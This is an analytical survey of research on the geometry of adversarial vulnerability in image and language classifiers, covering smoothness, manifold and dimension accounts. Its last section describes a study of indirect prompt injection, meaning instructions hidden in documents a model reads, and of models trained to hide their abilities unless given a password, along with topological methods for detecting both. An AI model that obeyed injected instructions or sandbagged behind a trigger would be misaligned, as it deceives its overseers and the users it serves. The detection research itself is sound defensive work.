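With half the units active and half the directions unused, the slope is at least 0.35. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of length 3 then shifts the score by 1, whereas an input with 3,072 entries of size about 1 has a length of about 55.

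Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small perpendicular perturbation flips the label, and that the same perturbation works for many inputs. This second theorem applies only when there are many more unused directions than hidden units. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this limits the network to at most eight hidden units. Photographs also don't lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components hold 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% gives the other directions some influence on training.

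Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduced the problem, since both shrink the unused part. This account fits the low-sensitivity version of the smoothness argument well because it explains where the steepness comes from. Haldar et al. (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. A larger gap between the dimensions of the data and the input space makes the network easier to attack off the manifold without affecting accuracy on natural data.

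#### Adding pixels that never vary

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, deliberately added input directions in which the data do not vary. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels, trained a ResNet-18 on the result, and attacked all the pixels with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 0.07% to zero. Resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack raised accuracy to 88.11% under PGD and 86.25% under AutoAttack.

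They conclude that the network gained accuracy by making its output change steeply with the inserted pixels, and that the output stays stable when the original pixels change. The recovery shows that the attacks worked mainly through the inserted pixels. But these made up 24 of every 25 pixels in that experiment, so they would dominate an attack even if the network were no more sensitive to them than to the original pixels. The attack also did not account for the reset. An attacker who knew about it would use the whole perturbation budget on the original pixels.

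Other settings in the same paper suggest that such an attack would succeed. When the enlarged picture was only twice as wide and high as the original, clean accuracy was 95.13%, but accuracy under PGD after the reset was 0.01%, so changes to the original pixels were enough to fool that network. The claimed trade-off with accuracy is also hard to see in these numbers, because the ordinary network had almost no robustness to lose.

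### Features that training learns too slowly

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, call features that vary a lot "on-manifold" and features that vary little "off-manifold". They attribute adversarial vulnerability to slow learning of the off-manifold features. The preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), illustrates this with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Only a less variable feature, the presence of a beak, separates the remaining cases.

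The argument concerns the step size of gradient descent. The loss curves most strongly along the weight for wing length, so the steps must be small enough for that direction. They are then too small for the beak. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues derive that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance weights grows as

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^2,$$

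where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of feature within a class. A ratio of 100 means about 10,000 times as many steps. The loss can meanwhile look as if training had finished. If wing lengths overlap by a share $\nu$, learning wing length alone brings the loss down to about $\nu \ln 2$, or 0.035 for an overlap of 5%.

The rate probably overstates the delay for a feature like the beak. The curvature along a weight depends on the mean square of its feature, which includes the distance between the class means. Gradient descent should therefore learn a feature fairly quickly if it differs greatly between classes, even if it hardly varies within each class. Learning is slow mainly when the gap between classes is also small, and then even a perfectly trained classifier has little margin in that direction.

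#### Very long training without adversarial examples

If slow learning is the cause, longer training should make networks more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on clean images for 1,000 epochs, using either Adam, a common optimizer, or a version of it that also estimates curvature and adjusts the step in each direction. The training loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under PGD attacks kept rising. With the curvature estimates, it reached about 80% on MNIST for perturbations of up to 0.3, compared with the 3.5% Mądry's group had reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of Adam gave about 60% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

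The CIFAR-10 figure would be remarkable if it held up, because ordinary networks score zero at that budget and the top adversarially trained network on RobustBench reaches only 73.71%. But hundreds of epochs at near-zero loss are also likely to make the softmax overconfident, which masks the gradients. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes how near the data lie to a decision boundary from whether a given attack reaches it, and PGD accuracy alone can't separate the two. Dividing the scores by a large constant before computing the attack's loss would be a simple check, and AutoAttack would be a better one.

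Networks with batch normalization did not benefit from longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to such networks approaching a solution with equal margins for all training examples instead of one with the widest possible margin.

Their theory also offers an explanation of adversarial training. Perturbing every image adds variance to the faint features, which brings $\sigma_\perp$ closer to $\sigma_\parallel$ and speeds up learning. This theory and the smoothness account are rival explanations of fragility. If the boundary lies in the wrong place because training has not used the beak, making the score smoother without moving the boundary leaves the adversarial examples unchanged.

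### Adversarial examples among natural images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, summarize their evidence that ordinary attacks leave the data manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. They found that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially the same as generalization to new data, while robustness to ordinary attacks is independent of generalization.

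Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, compared perturbations on and off the manifold. They trained a generative model, a network that turns random vectors into pictures. For each picture, they looked for one perturbation that had to produce another picture the model could generate and one without that restriction. The table gives the perturbation length, as a share of the picture's length, that is enough to change the labels of a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

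| Network | Generated pictures only | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For the ordinary Wide ResNet, the perturbation needed for a successful attack was about 30 times shorter when it could leave the manifold. Adversarial training made the needed perturbation 10 times longer for unrestricted attacks, but only 1.4 times longer for attacks restricted to generated pictures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from directions away from the data, which a spectrum of clean representations does not measure. The generated pictures only approximate real photographs, and a better search might find shorter perturbations of either kind.

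### A limit for every classifier

The same paper proves that no classifier can be very robust if the data come from a smooth generative model of high dimension. A latent vector $z$ with $d$ independent Gaussian entries produces an image $g(z)$. In the simplest case, the assumption is that

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|.$$

Here smoothness is a property of the map that generates the data. The classifier $f$ can be anything, including a person.

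For two equally likely classes, the proof has three steps:

1. The classifier divides the latent space into two regions, each with probability 1/2.
2. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, extending a region of probability 1/2 by a distance $t$ in every direction gives it a probability of at least $\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A half-space grows the least. At least a share $2\Phi(t)-1$ of all latent vectors is therefore within $t$ of the other class.
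3. Moving $z$ by $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. The share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length at most $\eta$ is thus at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta}{L}\right)-1.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ the share is 95%. If we scale the images to have the same average length as their latent vectors, that length is about $\sqrt d$. With $L = 1$, a perturbation of length $\eta = 2$ is then a fifth of a typical image's length for $d = 100$ and a fiftieth for $d = 10{,}000$.

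The limit is tight when the boundary is a flat surface through the centre of the latent space and $g$ stretches distances by exactly $L$. It gets stricter as the number of equally likely classes grows. A second theorem extends it to pairs of classifiers, showing that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of their adversarial perturbations.

Every perturbed image in the proof is one the model can generate, so the theorem doesn't rely on off-manifold perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues also show that, in principle, a classifier need not be much more vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. They modify the classifier so that it first finds the nearest image the model can generate and then labels that image. By the triangle inequality, any perturbation that fools the modified classifier is at least half as long as the shortest on-manifold perturbation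 that fools the original. The method requires a perfect generative model and an exact search for the nearest image.

#### Does the limit apply to photographs?

The theorem covers every change of label, including correct ones. Under its assumptions, a small change could turn a typical image of one class into an image of another, so even a perfect classifier would change its label. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a model that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

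Their measurements are also far from the limit. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 100$, the theorem guarantees only that a quarter of the pictures change label under some perturbation of at most a tenth of their length. That size is 50 times the unrestricted perturbation for the adversarially trained network in the table and 500 times the one for the ordinary Wide ResNet, so the theorem can't explain why those networks are so fragile or why one is more robust than the other.

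The assumption can fail if the classes are separated by gaps. Fawzi and colleagues allow the generative model to jump, but their limit then does not constrain robustness to perturbations shorter than the jump. Such gaps seem plausible, since Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are separated by about seven times the usual perturbation budget.

*Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) lists extensions of this kind of limit to broader data distributions and to models that generate each class separately. *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several other proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable, along with attempts to estimate how strongly the argument applies to real data sets. These proofs rely on concentration of measure, the property that any sizeable set, when extended by a short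 distance, covers almost all the data.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses "concentrated" in a different sense, to describe a class with most of its probability in a region of very small volume. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated. Natural images probably are, since nearly all possible pixel patterns look like noise. If so, proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for data spread evenly over a sphere or cube have little bearing on photographs.

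The limit is compatible with the smoothness account. It caps how robust any smoother network could be, but current networks are far enough below it for smoothness to matter.

### Intrinsic dimension and adversarial training

The effective dimension measures how evenly variance is spread over perpendicular directions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. A curve that winds through a hundred directions can have an effective dimension near 100, but its intrinsic dimension is 1.

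A common estimator, twoNN, uses the ratio $\mu$ of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension $I$,

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-I}, \qquad t \ge 1.$$

The median ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest is $2^{1/I}$, where $I$ is the intrinsic dimension. This ratio is 2 for a curve and about 1.035 for 20 dimensions, so in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

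*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to explain why adversarial training affects image and language models differently. The earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), reports that adversarial training improves robustness by about 40% on CIFAR-10 but lowers clean accuracy by 8%. For encoder models such as BERT, which turn a text into a representation for tasks like classification, it reports gains of about 10% in robustness and 1% in clean accuracy on a set of news articles.

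They measured the ratio of each layer's intrinsic dimension to its number of units in two encoder models, three image models and three decoder models, which generate text. The ratio fell with depth in the encoders and rose in the other models. They also estimated how far adversarial perturbations left the manifold by measuring the share of each perturbation that lay outside the leading principal components of clean data. This share was generally high where the ratio was low.

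Simple geometry predicts that pattern. If clean data vary in 20 directions of a 768-unit layer, a random perturbation has 97% of its squared length outside those directions. Adversarial training at the input would then produce mostly off-manifold examples for image models and more on-manifold examples for encoders. Altinisik and colleagues argue that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold ones improve accuracy on new data, which would explain the difference.

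To test this, they trained encoders with perturbations at the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, which was always the last one. BERT's robustness improved by 8.6%, 15.7% and 28.8% on three text collections, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. The saving in computation is less clear, because the earlier version reports that the method needs only 25–33% of the usual GPU time, while the 2025 abstract reports a cut of 25–33%.

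The experiment supports the method more than the explanation. In image models the first layer already has the lowest ratio, so the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training and doesn't test the explanation further. Images and texts also differ in many other ways, including the attacks, since an attacker usually has to replace whole words in a text. The explanation concerns which perturbations are used in training, and it is compatible with one based on smoothness, because training on off-manifold perturbations could work by making the network less steep in those directions.

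### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a more direct rival to the smoothness account. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They argue that if these manifolds extend in nearly every direction of the input space, any image will be close to every class's manifold, and a small perturbation can move it into the wrong one.

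Each class region was sampled by starting from an image of pure noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 0.9. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the effective dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the samples and about 20 for the photographs. The twoNN estimates of dimension for CIFAR-10 were at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for photographs.

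Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have class regions of lower effective dimension. In the most robust networks the dimension was about 250, still far above that of photographs. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognizable. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses, and its regions for those classes had effective dimensions of only 80, 133 and 140. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

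#### How much the starting noise contributes

Taken literally, the dimension of such a region is always 3,072, because a network's probabilities are continuous and an image inside the region stays there after any sufficiently small change. The effective dimension instead describes the spread of the samples, which depends on how the researchers drew them.

The starting images have equal variance in every direction. With $N$ samples in $D$ dimensions, untouched noise of this kind has an estimated effective dimension of about

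$$\frac{D}{1+D/N}.$$

For the million samples used here, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values Salvatore and colleagues found for ordinary networks. If a tiny change to a noise image produces a confident label, the samples are still essentially noise, and the high dimension mainly reflects how easy the network is to fool.

Results with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, also suggest this, since the estimated dimension was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The starting noise also makes it harder to interpret the finding that regions of higher dimension lie closer to random images, because samples that moved less from the noise keep more of its dimensions.

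This problem doesn't explain the whole trend, because the robust networks started from the same noise and ended with much lower dimensions. But the threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A robust network's region therefore excludes many ordinary photographs of the class and may contain mostly exaggerated examples, which could vary less.

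The comparison with people is also uneven, because the low figures describe collections of photographs rather than everything a person would recognize. A person still recognizes a cat under faint noise, and including every such noisy image would give the human region 3,072 dimensions too. Salvatore and colleagues infer from the dimensions that networks accept exponentially more images than people do. That may well be true, but the dimensions don't establish it, because a region can extend in every direction and still have a tiny volume.

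#### Dimension and distance

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a region as a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and an effective radius $R$. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2.$$

In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But the effect requires large ellipsoids, because when $R$ is close to zero, the two terms add up to $D/6$ whatever the ellipsoids' dimension. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation allowed by the usual limit of 8/255. The model shows how dimension could matter, but its distances are larger than those of real adversarial examples.

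In real networks, the squared distance from noise to a class region ranged from about 600 for the lowest dimensions to nearly zero for the highest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and closely correlated with those from noise, so the noise measurements are relevant to attacks. The measurements also fit the smoothness account. If a network's scores are steep relative to its margins, a short step from almost any image reaches another class, and samples drawn from noise will appear to fill the space.

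The two accounts would compete only if dimension had its own effect on robustness. Lowering the dimension of the class regions while holding slopes and margins fixed would test this, but the 18 networks differ in all three. A network can gain considerable robustness without all its class regions having low dimension. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had effective dimensions from 1,397 to 3,016, and at least one of its regions still appeared to fill nearly the whole space.

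### The shape of language-model activations under attack

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, looked for geometric signs of attack in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They studied two attacks, neither of which is a small perturbation. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. In the other, a model is trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password.

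They used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale. Each point was the activity of one layer at the last token (unit of text) of a prompt. The method joins all points closer than some distance and gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each event happens.

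Prompts with injected instructions produced point clouds whose points joined up at larger distances and formed fewer loops. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the points are further apart. They found similar signs of it for both attacks and in every model they tested.

In Mistral 7B, a simple classifier using these topological summaries separated clean from injected prompts perfectly at all five layers tested, but each summary described 4,096 prompts at once. Classifying single prompts is harder, and a standard linear method did so with 99.5% success at the first layer and 100% at the others. The summaries are therefore more useful for describing the difference between clean and injected prompts than for detecting an attack. The difference could also come partly from the prompts' content, because an injected prompt contains an additional task. Comparing injected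 prompts with prompts that contain an equally long but harmless additional task would help to separate this effect from that of the attack.

The study neither supports nor competes with the smoothness account, because its summaries compare whole collections of different prompts. Smoothness concerns how far one input's representation moves when that input changes slightly. To test it in the same models, one could change a prompt's numerical input representation by a small, bounded amount and measure how far each layer's activity moves relative to the margin of the model's answer.
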